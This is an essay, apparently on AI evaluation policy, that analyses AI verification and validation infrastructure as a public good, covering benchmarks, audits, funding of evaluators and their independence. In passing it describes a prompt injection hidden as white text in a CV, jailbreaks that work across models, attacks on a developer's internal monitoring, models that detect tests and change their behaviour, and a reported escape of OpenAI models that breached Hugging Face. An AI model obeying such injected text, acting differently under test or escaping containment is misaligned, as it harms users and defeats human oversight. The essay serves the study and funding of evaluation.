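# Verification and validation infrastructure for AI as a public good: funding, access and sharing

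## What AI verification consists of and what makes something a public good

Verification and validation of artificial intelligence means checking what an AI system can do, whether it meets its specification, and whether it serves the people who use it. Aviation, medicine and accounting have long had such checks, with laboratories, standards and professional bodies to support them. The equivalent infrastructure for AI is new. An evaluator needs test questions, software to run them, computers, subject experts, permission to examine the system and agreed criteria for passing. Companies, universities, charities and governments each supply some of this, and part of the benefit goes to people who paid for none of it. For example, a hospital choosing a diagnostic model can read a test result that a university paid for. Economists call a good with this property, in its purest form, a public good,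 and they expect markets to supply too little of it. Whether AI verification is a public good depends on what it consists of.

### Verification and validation

Verification and validation are different checks, and a system can pass one and fail the other. Verification means checking that a system meets its stated specification, or that a claim about it is true. Validation means checking that a system does what its users and the people it affects need from it in real use.

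Suppose a retailer orders a model that ranks job applicants. The specification requires it to agree with the firm's past recruiters on at least 90 per cent of a sample of old applications and to rank a hundred CVs in under a minute. The supplier tests both, an outside laboratory repeats the tests, and the model passes. Six months later, store managers complain about the people they are getting. The old recruiters had marked down anyone with a gap in their employment, so the model does too, and capable parents returning to work no longer reach an interview. Verification correctly showed that the model met its specification, but the specification required agreement with the recruiters, while the managers needed people who would do the job well. A validation study would have compared the rankings with later performance at work and looked at whom the model turned away. A model can also fail verification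 over a difference no manager would notice, such as taking 65 seconds to rank the CVs.

The *Outline* (2025), a proposal for an international standard by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction, using definitions from ISO 9000, a quality management standard. It adds that validation requires knowledge of the user and the setting, while verification does not. A developer understands its model but seldom knows how a bank or clinic will use it, and a clinic that knows what it needs cannot inspect the model's internals.

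This affects how widely people can share the results. If a laboratory verifies a developer's claim about a model's error rate on a given task, every buyer with that task can use the finding, but the retailer's validation of its hiring model is of little use to a hospital. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay based on interviews with professional AI testers, points out that one underlying model may handle customer service, clinical recommendations and loan decisions, and that each use has its own ways of failing. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that marketing the same product to under-18s instead of adults changes the test completely.

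### What TEVV covers

Government documents usually group these activities as TEVV, for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST uses evaluation as the broad term for any documented judgement of how far a system meets a set of criteria, rather than as the second of four steps. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Testing is one of several methods, and it requires a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. For example, timing the hiring model on a hundred CVs is a test used for verification, while interviewing the store managers helps with validation but isn't a test in NIST's sense.

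The vocabulary has not settled. At the end of July 2026, NIST's project page still listed the TEVV standard as a draft outline. A week later, NIST published a method for designing assessments, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and again invited comments on what the four words mean. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "verification" for confirming any specific claim or commitment, such as a company's figure for the computing power used to train a model. The two usages overlap, since a statement that a system meets its specification is also a claim. Imprecise use of terms causes more trouble in practice. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN complained to Fathom that an "AI audit" may mean a review of a company's governance or a search for bias in a model's output, and that a clear description of what is being examined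 is usually missing.

### Benchmark runs, red teams, audits and proofs

In a benchmark run, an evaluator gives a system a fixed set of tasks and applies a scoring rule. For the hiring model, the tasks might be 2,000 old applications, each labelled with the right decision. Software, often another language model, normally does the scoring. NAAIMES (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, values such automated evaluations because they scale and treat different models alike. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, announced in January 2026, NIST recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but concedes that they cannot meet every objective. Chowdhury goes further and calls a benchmark a test, not an evaluation, because an evaluation also includes defining the scope, choosing methods,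 and analysing and reporting the findings.

Red-teamers act as an attacker or a careless user and try to make the system fail. For example, they might hide white text in a CV that instructs a hiring model to rank the applicant first. If the trick works, it shows that the weakness exists, but not how often real applicants would exploit it. A team that finds no weaknesses may have run out of time or ideas. NIST warns that AI practitioners use the term "red teaming" inconsistently, both with one another and with other fields, so readers can learn little from the label alone about what a team did.

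An audit covers the organisation as well as the system. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines activities, records, technologies and claims, to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An auditor of the hiring model's supplier would read the training records, find out who approved the release, interview staff, and might order a new benchmark run. Audits differ in how much the auditor has to trust the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At level one the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and at level four the auditor can rule out material deception by it. They place the best current practice at level one and judge levels three and four not yet feasible.

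A formal proof shows that, under stated assumptions, a property holds for every permitted input. An engineer might prove that the code that prepares applications for a hiring model always deletes the applicant's name. Nobody knows how to prove that the model itself will treat equally good applicants alike, and NIST says that formal verification of large models is not generally achievable. ISO/IEC, the international standards organisations, still include formal methods alongside simulation and evaluation in a draft specification for analysing AI systems, which is reasonable because these systems also contain a lot of ordinary software. Where proof is not possible, people checking AI systems assess how likely a claim is to be true. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood evidence and argument can raise or lower.

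Estimating how likely a model is to fail costs money because it takes many trials. Suppose the hiring model completes 300 independent trials without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent, because a model with that failure rate has roughly a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 trials (0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05). To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the evaluator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, all representative of real use. If the model is updated, the evaluator may have to start again.

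### The parts and the people

The infrastructure behind this work has eight main parts, four of which are described here. Software tools load the test questions, pass them to the AI system and record its answers; Fathom names HELM and Inspect as open-source examples. Test sets contain the questions and the scoring rules. Computing power is needed to run the system, sometimes many thousands of times. Doctors, recruiters, security specialists and statisticians provide expert labour by writing the questions, attacking the system and judging its responses.

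Access to models ranges from what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, in which the evaluator can send queries and read the outputs, to access to a model's internals and the company's records and staff. Standards define an adequate test or an acceptable result. Chowdhury currently works these out with each client, so one firm's figures are hard to compare with another's. Accreditation lets buyers know which evaluators are competent and independent. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, would build accreditation first because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Most outsiders see only the published results.

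Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, sort the people and institutions involved into six kinds:

- Model providers build AI systems, test them internally and adjust their training in response to public scores.
- Evaluation providers, among them universities, independent laboratories and auditors, design tests and publish scores, and some of them sell services to the companies they evaluate.
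- Consumers, from individuals to large organisations, use scores as a stand-in for qualities they cannot judge directly.
- Regulators read public results and can order tests or disclosure, but they do not observe a model's capabilities for themselves.
- Funders, including investors, foundations and government agencies, direct money partly towards whoever scores well.
- Media outlets choose which scores and failures the rest hear about.

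Standards bodies, which write the criteria, and accreditors, which judge the evaluators, also belong on the list. Dave and colleagues describe evaluation as shared measurement infrastructure that all these groups act on. That description is fair for the scores but fits some of the inputs badly, and the economic categories explain why.

### Kinds of good

Economists classify goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep non-payers from using it. A sandwich is both, which makes it a private good. A club good is excludable but not rival, at least until it gets crowded. The usual example is a subscription television channel. A common-pool resource, such as fish in the open sea, is rival but hard to keep people from using. A public good is neither rival nor excludable. A published theorem is one example, because anyone can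 use it without leaving less for others.

An externality is an effect on someone outside a transaction. If an insurer pays to test a medical model and the result becomes public, patients elsewhere benefit without paying, which is a positive externality. If a developer trains its model on a public test, the model's score becomes less informative for everyone who relies on that test, which is a negative externality.

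Whether something is a public good depends on how people can use it, regardless of who provides it. School meals are private goods in the economist's sense even when governments pay for them, while free software written by volunteers comes close to being a public good. Exclusion is also partly a matter of choice. An evaluator can sell its report to subscribers, as a club good, or publish it online, after which it can no longer control who reads it.

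Test questions need a further distinction, because their value can depend on who has seen them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express this in a formula for how well a single question separates the leading models from one another:

*d* = φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Here θ is the difficulty of the question and *c* is the capability of the best current models. The function φ peaks when the two are equal, since a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't distinguish between them. The term *z* measures exposure from 0 to 1, meaning how predictable the question has become because it or a close variant appeared in training data or because developers tuned their systems to the test. At an exposure of 0.8, the question keeps a fifth of its power, whatever its difficulty. The formula is an assumption that Esposito and Zhang have not fitted to data,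 but it separates two ways that tests become less useful. Progress in AI raises *c*, which affects every test, even a secret one, while disclosure raises *z*, which an evaluator can partly control.

### Sorting the parts

The table applies these distinctions to each part. It lists published test sets separately from held-out ones, whose questions the evaluator keeps secret, because the two differ so much.

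| Part | Does use diminish it? | Can others be excluded? | Does sharing spoil it? | Nearest type of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software tools | No | No, once the code is out under an open licence | No | Public good |
| Published test set | Yes, when developers train on it or tune to it | No | Yes | Common-pool resource |
| Held-out test set | Slowly, if each run shows the questions to the developer | Yes | Yes, if the questions leak | Club good |
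| Computing power | Yes | Yes | No, but each user gets less | Private good |
| Expert labour | Yes, an hour goes to one job | Yes | No, but each user gets less | Private good |
| Access to models | Hardly for simple queries; yes for staff time and supervised inspection | Yes, by the developer | It can, if secrets or security details leak | Club good for queries, private good for deep access |
| Standards | No | Only if the publisher charges for the text | No, wide adoption makes them more useful | Public good if free, club good if sold |
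| Accreditation | The scheme no, the assessors' time yes | Yes | Yes, if weak evaluators get the same mark | Club good |
| Published results | No | No | No, though they go out of date | Public good |

The parts of verification infrastructure therefore differ in how close they come to being public goods. Open tools come close, because one laboratory can download Inspect without leaving less of it for others. The main economic difficulty is finding someone to maintain the code when nobody has to pay for it. Computing power is a private good, because a chip running one evaluator's trials cannot run another's at the same time, and its owner can refuse access to anyone. A government or charity may still give computing power away, for instance to university researchers, but it must ration it.

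Expert labour also looks like a private good, since a toxicologist's time can be bought by the hour, but people who never hire a toxicologist still benefit from the profession's existence. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical paper on people who hand their thinking over to AI, models a society's general capacity to check AI outputs as a public good. When a person stops practising a skill, she bears some of the loss, and everyone who relied on there being enough competent checkers bears the rest. If the argument also holds for evaluators, paying for their time does not by itself pay for training their successors.

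Of the parts of AI verification, tests fit the definition of a public good least well. Esposito and Zhang describe the validity of benchmarks as a public good, which seems right for the information in a trustworthy score. But the stock of unexposed questions behind the score is more like a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, when the questions are public, and more like a club good when they are secret. Publishing a secret test uses it up. NIST has built its AI Technology Evaluation programme around blind test data for this reason, according to the trade outlet PYMNTS in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme has started small, with three tests and results from a single model, according to NIST's own road map. Esposito and Zhang suggest keeping the live questions secret and publishing the procedures for writing, scoring and replacing them.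 This would share part of a test without spoiling it, though outsiders would have to trust whoever guards the questions.

Published results best fit the definition of a public good, but they go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its system. The public therefore needs a continuing supply of results, and producing each one uses computer time, expert hours and access that a developer can withhold, all of which are private goods. Free software is little help to an evaluator who cannot access the model, and an evaluator with a grant of computing power still needs a test to which the model has not been exposed.

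### An early statement of the case

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* argued for building such mechanisms before today's systems existed. By 2020 many AI companies had adopted non-binding ethical principles, but outsiders had little way to tell whether the companies followed them. The report compares this with flying, where passengers rely on the technologies, laws and institutions around an aeroplane rather than on the manufacturer's publicity about safety. It argues that AI developers should make claims precise enough to be proved false, and that other people should have the means to check them.

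The report's ten recommendations cover institutions, software and hardware. The institutional ones are third-party audits, red-team exercises, rewards for finding bias and safety flaws, and the sharing of information about incidents. The software ones are audit trails in safety-critical uses, research into how models reach their outputs, and tools that protect privacy. The hardware ones are security features in AI chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and more government funding for academic computing, so that researchers can test what companies claim. According to the report, developers also have a reason to want these measures, because a company that can verify that its rivals are not cutting corners is under less pressure to do so itself.

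Funding was already an open question when the report was written, and its first recommendation is to create a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits. The report also acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified, and that checking claims does not by itself align a developer's incentives with the public interest.

Since then, UK AISI and CAISSI (then called CAISI), the British and American governments' testing bodies, have examined some models before release and found safety problems that the developers later fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues. But in January 2026 they found that most third-party assessments still relied on public information, and that developers who did open their records could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments.

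## Whether markets supply too little verification

Economists expect markets to undersupply public goods, but markets do provide many things that benefit people who don't pay for them, such as attractive shop fronts. The severity of any shortage of AI verification depends on how much of its value producers capture and whether anyone else has a reason to pay for it.

### The underinvestment model

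Esposito and Zhang treat the problem as a choice about how much to spend on a benchmark. Let *I* be the investment, which covers recruiting experts, checking their questions and replacing questions that have leaked. Investment raises the benchmark's validity, *B*, meaning how much its scores reveal about the real quality of AI systems. Society gets a value *V(B)* from that validity, and the investment costs *C(I)*. A planner acting for everyone would maximise *V(B)* − *C(I)*, and would therefore keep investing until the last pound spent produced exactly one pound of extra value:

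*V′(B)* · ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C′(I)*

On the left, *V′(B)* is the value of a little more validity, and ∂*B*/∂*I* is how much validity a little more investment adds. On the right, *C′(I)* is the cost of that extra investment.

A private producer captures only part of the value as income. Esposito and Zhang call the share appropriability and write it as α, a number between 0 and 1. The producer maximises α*V(B)* − *C(I)* and stops investing when

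α*V′(B)* · ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C′(I)*

The producer pays the full cost of any extra investment but receives only a fraction of the benefit, so it invests less than a planner would.

An invented example shows how far private investment can fall short of the best level for society. Suppose that investing £*I* thousand in a benchmark produces £100√*I* thousand of value for society. Each extra pound then adds £50/√*I* of value, which is more than a pound until investment reaches £2.5 million. A producer who captures a fifth of the value gains only £10/√*I* from each extra pound and stops at £100,000.

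| Share captured (α) | Investment | Value to society | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.5 | 625 | 2,500 | 1,875 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |

The producer in the bottom row isn't being short-sighted. If it invested the full 2,500, it would earn 1,000 and lose 1,500.

In this example the producer invests 4 per cent of the optimum, but that figure depends heavily on the assumption that value grows with the square root of investment. If value grew with the fifth root, so that returns diminished faster, the same producer would invest about 13 per cent of the optimum. The conclusion that the producer underinvests requires only that extra investment brings diminishing returns, the producer cares only about income, nobody else contributes, and α is below 1. Esposito and Zhang assume that α is below 1 but do not measure it, so their model does not show how small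 a share of the value the producer of any real benchmark captures.

How much a producer invests also depends on which part of the value it captures. Suppose a company gives away a basic league table of models and sells detailed results to banks. It might capture a small share of the benchmark's total value but most of the value of any improvement, because the banks pay for the improvements. It would then invest nearly the socially optimal amount. The equations use a single α for both shares, so they cannot represent this case.

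Esposito and Zhang also describe how markets could supply too many tests that flatter AI developers' own systems. Developers gain from such tests, and a developer with influence over a benchmark can push for questions that its model answers well. The more the score matters to customers and regulators, the more the developer gains from doing so. Esposito and Zhang call the combination of too few independent tests and too many flattering ones a "dual market failure". If they are right, the total number of benchmarks is a poor measure of whether the market works.

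They do have some data on costs, from over 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who worked through micro1, a company that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI. The professionals earned more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after allowing for field, credentials and experience. This supports the assumption that good questions become more expensive as AI models improve and only harder questions can separate them. The data don't help estimate α, because an expert's pay doesn't measure how much other people gain from the finished test.

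### What buyers cannot see

A producer's income also depends on whether buyers can recognise quality. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a market for used cars in which sellers know which cars are bad, or "lemons", and buyers do not. AI markets could have the same problem. Suppose half the hiring models on sale are safe and half are not. A safe model costs £8,000 to supply and is worth £10,000 to a buyer, while an unsafe one costs £3,000 and is worth £4,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, £7,000. Suppliers of safe models can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave. Buyers then realise that only unsafe models remain and offer £4,000. Safe models are no longer sold, even though each is worth £2,000 more to a buyer than it costs to supply.

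Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, apply Akerlof's argument to companies that pay for safety teams and red-teaming. Such a company cannot charge more for its care, because a careless rival can make the same claims. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small, and investors may not act on what they tell a researcher, but the gap between the two answers is what Akerlof's argument would predict. Papakonstantinou and colleagues doubt that voluntary disclosure would close it. A company that documents its model's weaknesses gives useful material to competitors and to lawyers who might sue it.

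The AI market as a whole has not collapsed in the way Akerlof described. Fathom's *The Missing Layer* gives an estimate of $37 billion for business spending on generative AI in 2025, more than triple the year before. Buyers can judge many qualities, such as whether a model writes code that runs. The lemons argument applies to the qualities they can't observe before something goes wrong, including most safety properties. A more plausible prediction than collapse is that developers will compete on the qualities customers can see and spend too little on the rest.

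Independent tests don't solve this problem, because buyers have the same difficulty telling a good test from a poor one. Dave Garland, who runs the investment arm of the US National Association of Realtors, told Fathom that when a vendor claims independent validation, he first asks who did it and who had financial leverage over them. He regards a badge bought from a small compliance firm after a restricted demonstration as marketing. Rumman Chowdhury said that businesses have no standard way to vet an AI evaluator and no shared definition of independence. Fathom campaigns for government-licensed evaluators and so has an interest in reporting such complaints, but other people in the trade have said similar things.

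A careful evaluator might charge £100,000 to run tens of thousands of trials on a hiring model, while a careless competitor charges £5,000 to watch a demonstration. Both issue a report headed "independently tested". If customers treat the reports alike, developers will buy the cheaper one, and the careful evaluator will have to test less thoroughly or close. Customers may not discover the difference through experience. A clinic using a model that fails once in 10,000 uses could go for months without a failure, and might never learn that the evaluator had missed the fault.

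### Harm to outsiders

Even a well-informed developer and buyer will skip some worthwhile tests when other people bear the risk. Suppose a £1 million test would save the developer and the buyer a combined £600,000 in expected losses, and save everyone else £3 million. The two companies have no financial reason to pay for it, although the total benefit is more than three times the cost.

In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (CNBC, *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Hugging Face had no say in how carefully OpenAI tested its containment.

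The law can make those responsible pay such costs. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to test, and in principle full liability would remove the problem. But a victim may be unable to trace the harm to a model, or the damage may exceed what the company owns. Lawsuits may also target the wrong company. According to Fathom, consumers usually sue the business whose name is on the product, not the supplier of the underlying model. A small mortgage lender may then pay for a fault that only the model's developer could have found. Moving all liability to developers would create the opposite problem because, as Fathom acknowledges, developers often can't see how their customers use the models.

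The benefits of knowing about faults spread just as widely. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* observes that many jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, work on different companies' systems. A developer that pays to discover a jailbreak can quietly protect its own product. If it shares the discovery, it also protects its rivals' customers, but it receives nothing for doing so and may attract bad publicity.

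### The case for the market

The lemons argument also gives people a reason to pay for verification, so there may be more room for private supply than first appears. In the example above, a supplier of safe models loses the whole market because it cannot prove that its models are safe. It would pay up to £2,000 per sale for convincing proof, the difference between what the model costs and what an informed buyer would pay. Wherever buyers distrust suppliers, an evaluator with a good reputation can sell its assessments, and it has a strong reason not to ruin that reputation for one client.

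AI developers use outside evaluators partly because they learn from them. METR, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI models, reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and had found several new vulnerabilities. This gave Anthropic a chance to fix them before someone hostile found them, a private benefit large enough to justify a good deal of testing. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, accepts that third-party assessments can, "in appropriate contexts", bring expertise and build confidence in safety claims.

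Developers have gone further since the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic has agreed to pay Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to embed staff at Anthropic and test its safeguards. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI for doing this voluntarily, but judges that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than the promise. So developers do demand verification, but they decide how much of it to accept.

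Businesses that use AI have stronger reasons to pay for verification, because they are responsible for the results. Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, checks its AI-assisted clinical tools with automated scoring, human sign-off and measured error rates. Girish Nadkarni, its chief AI officer, told Fathom that outside auditors for every use would be unworkable, but that they are becoming almost standard for high-risk decisions. Garland thinks that a lack of assurance is the main thing stopping older industries from adopting AI. If he is right, the potential market for assurance is large. Spending on it equal to one per cent of the $37 billion that businesses spent on generative AI in 2025 would be $370 million a year.

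Some of these customers already support a commercial sector. Vals AI sells benchmarks that measure how well models do industry-specific work, and investors put $40 million into it in a funding round announced in August 2026. Its chief executive told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Investors expect to get their money back, so they presumably think Vals AI can capture a fair share of the value it creates. This is evidence against a very low α, at least for tests of commercial usefulness.

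Other industries have gone further and built verification systems themselves, without waiting for a government to create a public laboratory. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim in 1865, local boiler owners founded a society to inspect their boilers. Similar associations spread across Germany and grew into TÜV, whose companies now test lifts, cars and many other products. In Chicago in 1894, the electrical engineer William Merrill founded the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which still exists. The money came from fire insurers, who were paying for fires caused by the new electric lighting.

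### Boilers, fires and AI

These precedents are the best evidence that private industry can supply verification, but only some uses of AI resemble them. Boiler owners and fire insurers bore much of the loss themselves, since an explosion destroyed the owner's factory and a faulty lamp left the insurer with a claim to pay. A hospital using a diagnostic model is in roughly the same position, because a bad model can lead to lawsuits and drive patients away. But a developer whose model helps a stranger attack another company's computers doesn't bear much of the loss unless the law makes it pay.

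Fire insurers could also learn from their claims which fittings caused fires and check whether tested products caused fewer. By contrast, Fathom reports that insurers covering AI lack the loss data and independent assessments they rely on in other lines of business, so cover is either unavailable or very expensive. Insurance may become an important source of demand for evaluations later, but somebody has to pay for them before insurers know what a good one is worth to them.

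One inspection of a boiler or a lamp remains useful for a long time, because a boiler changes slowly and a factory makes thousands of copies of the same lamp. Findings about an AI model can be out of date within weeks, and the same input can produce different outputs, so inspection schedules designed for such products are a poor guide for AI.

A boiler certificate also applied to only one boiler, and owners had to pay for an inspection to get it, so inspections were fairly easy to sell. Validation of a particular company's hiring model is similar. Research into whether a widely used model could help someone build a weapon is harder to sell, because if it finds the danger, everyone is safer whether or not they bought the report. The precedents therefore carry over well to ordinary products with identifiable buyers, but poorly to rare, widespread harms from general-purpose models.

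Funding verification collectively should be easier in one respect for AI than it was for boilers. Each of the thousands of boiler owners could hope that the others would pay, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so they can notice when one of them fails to contribute. They also share an interest in preventing disasters, since a disaster at one company could bring regulation on them all. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that they pool money in a common fund. Their small number makes that feasible, although it might also make it easy for them to agree on a fund with undemanding assessments.

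Government helped both TÜV and Underwriters Laboratories succeed. German authorities came to accept the TÜV associations' inspections in place of visits by state officials, which gave owners another reason to join, and American building codes helped create demand for tested electrical products. Law is beginning to create similar demand for AI audits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes an Illinois statute, SB 315, that requires large developers of advanced models to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. This guarantees evaluators some customers, but those customers may not want a thorough audit and may simply look for the cheapest one the law accepts.

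### When more evaluation gives false comfort

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* disputes the assumption made so far that more evaluation would be better. It argues that companies should have to show that their work is safe, and that evaluators reverse this burden of proof because companies may carry on until an outsider shows that a particular system is dangerous. It also quotes the UK AISI's statement that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety, but a customer or minister who hears that a model "passed government tests" may never read that caveat.

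An outside test can increase harm if it leads customers to stop monitoring models themselves. For example, if ten of 100 models have a serious flaw and customers' own monitoring catches eight of them, two cause harm. An outside test that catches half the flawed models before release would leave five. If customers keep monitoring, they catch four of those five, and only one causes harm. If they see the pass mark and stop monitoring, all five cause harm, which is worse than having no outside test, even though the test is equally accurate in both cases.

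Two trends make this more worrying. First, Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that advanced models are increasingly able to detect a test and adjust their behaviour, so tests may miss the most in the systems that most need checking. Second, Leicht describes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* how developers use mildly frightening results to advertise the power of their models. He fears that audiences will gradually get used to findings that ought to alarm them and come to see evaluators as part of the companies' publicity.

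Defenders of evaluation reply that a legislature can more easily require a test that already exists than one nobody has designed. They can also point out that, without outside tests, customers and ministers would often have only the company's own assurances. Both replies seem to me to answer the claim that evaluation should stop, but they do not remove the risk that people relax too much after a system passes.

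The objection also affects the underinvestment model less than it might seem to, because Esposito and Zhang assume that investment raises validity, and a weak test that misleads its audience does not raise it. Society can have both too many reassuring tests and too few informative ones. But the objection is a good reason to be careful with counts of evaluations and totals of money, which make up most of the available evidence.

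### How much verification there is

Developers usually release an advanced model with a system card, which describes the model and the tests behind the decision to release it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. It mapped 519 evaluations, about seven per card. Developers carried out 68 per cent of them internally, which leaves a little over two outside evaluations per card on average.

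The same few outside evaluators appeared in the cards of several developers, and some received funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The study also found that funding was significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce, with a small group of charities, companies and governments recurring as funders.

The mapping can include only what evaluators and funders disclose. A developer chooses what goes into its system card, so the card may omit confidential outside tests, as well as research published after the release. The percentages also give every evaluation equal weight, so an outside team's three weeks of work inside a company counts the same as an afternoon's run of a standard benchmark. The 68 per cent figure is therefore a reasonable description of what developers report, but a weak estimate of how much checking outsiders do.

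*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined a different kind of test, for effects such as bias, loss of privacy and environmental cost. It drew on 186 reports that developers published with their models, 248 third-party sources, and interviews with developers. The developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and in some areas, including environmental impact, it was declining. One would expect this if developers mainly test what helps them improve or sell a model. Together, the two studies suggest that the shortage depends on the subject, and that a large internal testing budget may do little for people whose interests the developer has no commercial reason to protect.

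There are also few specialised organisations. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues named METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of private evaluators of advanced AI, alongside a few government agencies. They said developer participation was voluntary and limited to a few companies. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC.

However, money has recently arrived very quickly. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to its tax filing, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. The two figures are not directly comparable, because contributions are money received in a year, whereas donors may pay out a commitment over several years. METR's income is also uneven. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced that the Audacious Project, a collaboration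 between large donors, had raised about $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND, of which about $17 million would support METR.

Other organisations have also raised large sums. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, which had given it $8.5 million in April 2025. Epoch AI maintains the FrontierMath benchmark but also does a lot of research that isn't verification, so only part of the grant belongs in a total for the sector. Unlike these grants, Vals AI's $40 million came from investors who expect a return.

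### Reading the figures

The gap between these amounts and the tens of billions that leading AI developers have raised is weak evidence that verification is badly underfunded. Accountants may earn less than their clients, but that alone would not mean there was too little accountancy. Since published results are open to everyone, society may not need many copies of the same test. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and much of their internal testing may be excellent.

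A better sign of under-supply would be tests that nobody runs even though their value clearly exceeds their cost. There is some evidence of this. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its three main areas of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. METR had an incentive to say so because it was seeking donations, but the request was specific, and later commitments, which far exceeded the $15 million total, suggest that donors agreed. For METR at least, money may now be a smaller obstacle than finding people or getting access to companies. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports complaints about short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks. One interviewee attributed all three to evaluators' dependence on companies' voluntary cooperation. More money would directly solve only the problem of expensive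 benchmarks.

The recent surge doesn't disprove the underinvestment argument either, because the amount that society needs may have grown as well. If AI became so widely used that the benchmark worth 100√*I* was worth 200√*I* for the same investment, a producer who captures a fifth of the value would raise its investment from 100 to 400. But the optimum would rise from 2,500 to 10,000, so the shortfall would quadruple along with spending.

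Who pays for verification also matters. METR relies on donations, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face breach. Donors often fund work because they think the market won't. Their donations show that someone outside the market values the work, but they don't show that the market would have paid for it. Tech Policy Press argues that philanthropy has filled the gap so far but is too unpredictable and too small to support a larger system.

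Donations can replace private spending. In the original example, the producer wants total investment to reach 100, whoever provides it. If a charity gives 60, the producer can cut its own contribution to 40 and get the same benchmark for less. The charity has to give more than 100 before the total rises. Real developers won't cut their spending by the full amount of a donation, since an outside test is rarely a perfect substitute for their own. But a company that can get a respected evaluator's work for free has less reason to pay for it, so part of a growing charitable budget could be funding work that the company would otherwise have bought.

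## Who pays evaluators, and how payment affects independence

An AI developer can pay for an outside evaluation or get one free from an evaluator funded by donations. Under several recent proposals, the developer would pay into a fund or buy insurance, and someone else would choose the evaluator. The same people might run the same tests in each case, but their incentives to report bad results would differ. Those incentives depend on who chooses the evaluator as well as who pays. A developer that pays for an evaluation but can't choose the evaluator or replace it after a bad report has little influence over the findings.

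### When the developer pays

Suppose an evaluator has a contract worth $2 million a year to test a developer's models. After a favourable report, there is a 90 per cent chance that the developer will renew the contract. After an unfavourable report, the chance is 40 per cent. The evaluator's expected fees for next year are therefore:

- after a favourable report, 0.9 × $2 million = $1.8 million
- after an unfavourable report, 0.4 × $2 million = $0.8 million

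A candid but unfavourable report costs the evaluator $1 million in expected fees, and more if it looks further ahead. A contract with a 90 per cent chance of renewal every year lasts ten years on average, so winning next year's renewal is worth about $20 million in fees over time. A single unfavourable report halves the chance of renewal, which costs the evaluator about $10 million. These figures are fees, not profits, and an evaluator with other clients waiting would lose much less.

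If an outside body sets the fee at $2 million and assigns next year's work by lottery, the evaluator's chance of getting that work doesn't depend on what it reports. It therefore loses no income by being candid. The developer can still provide the money, as long as it can't change the fee or pick the evaluator.

An evaluator under pressure can favour the developer without lying. It can run 300 trials when 3,000 would have been better, accept the developer's explanation of a borderline failure, or call a serious weakness a "limitation" late in a long report. Each decision may look reasonable by itself, and the evaluator may sincerely believe in all of them. Tech Policy Press cites research on financial auditing which found that such incentives systematically biased auditors' conclusions towards what managers wanted.

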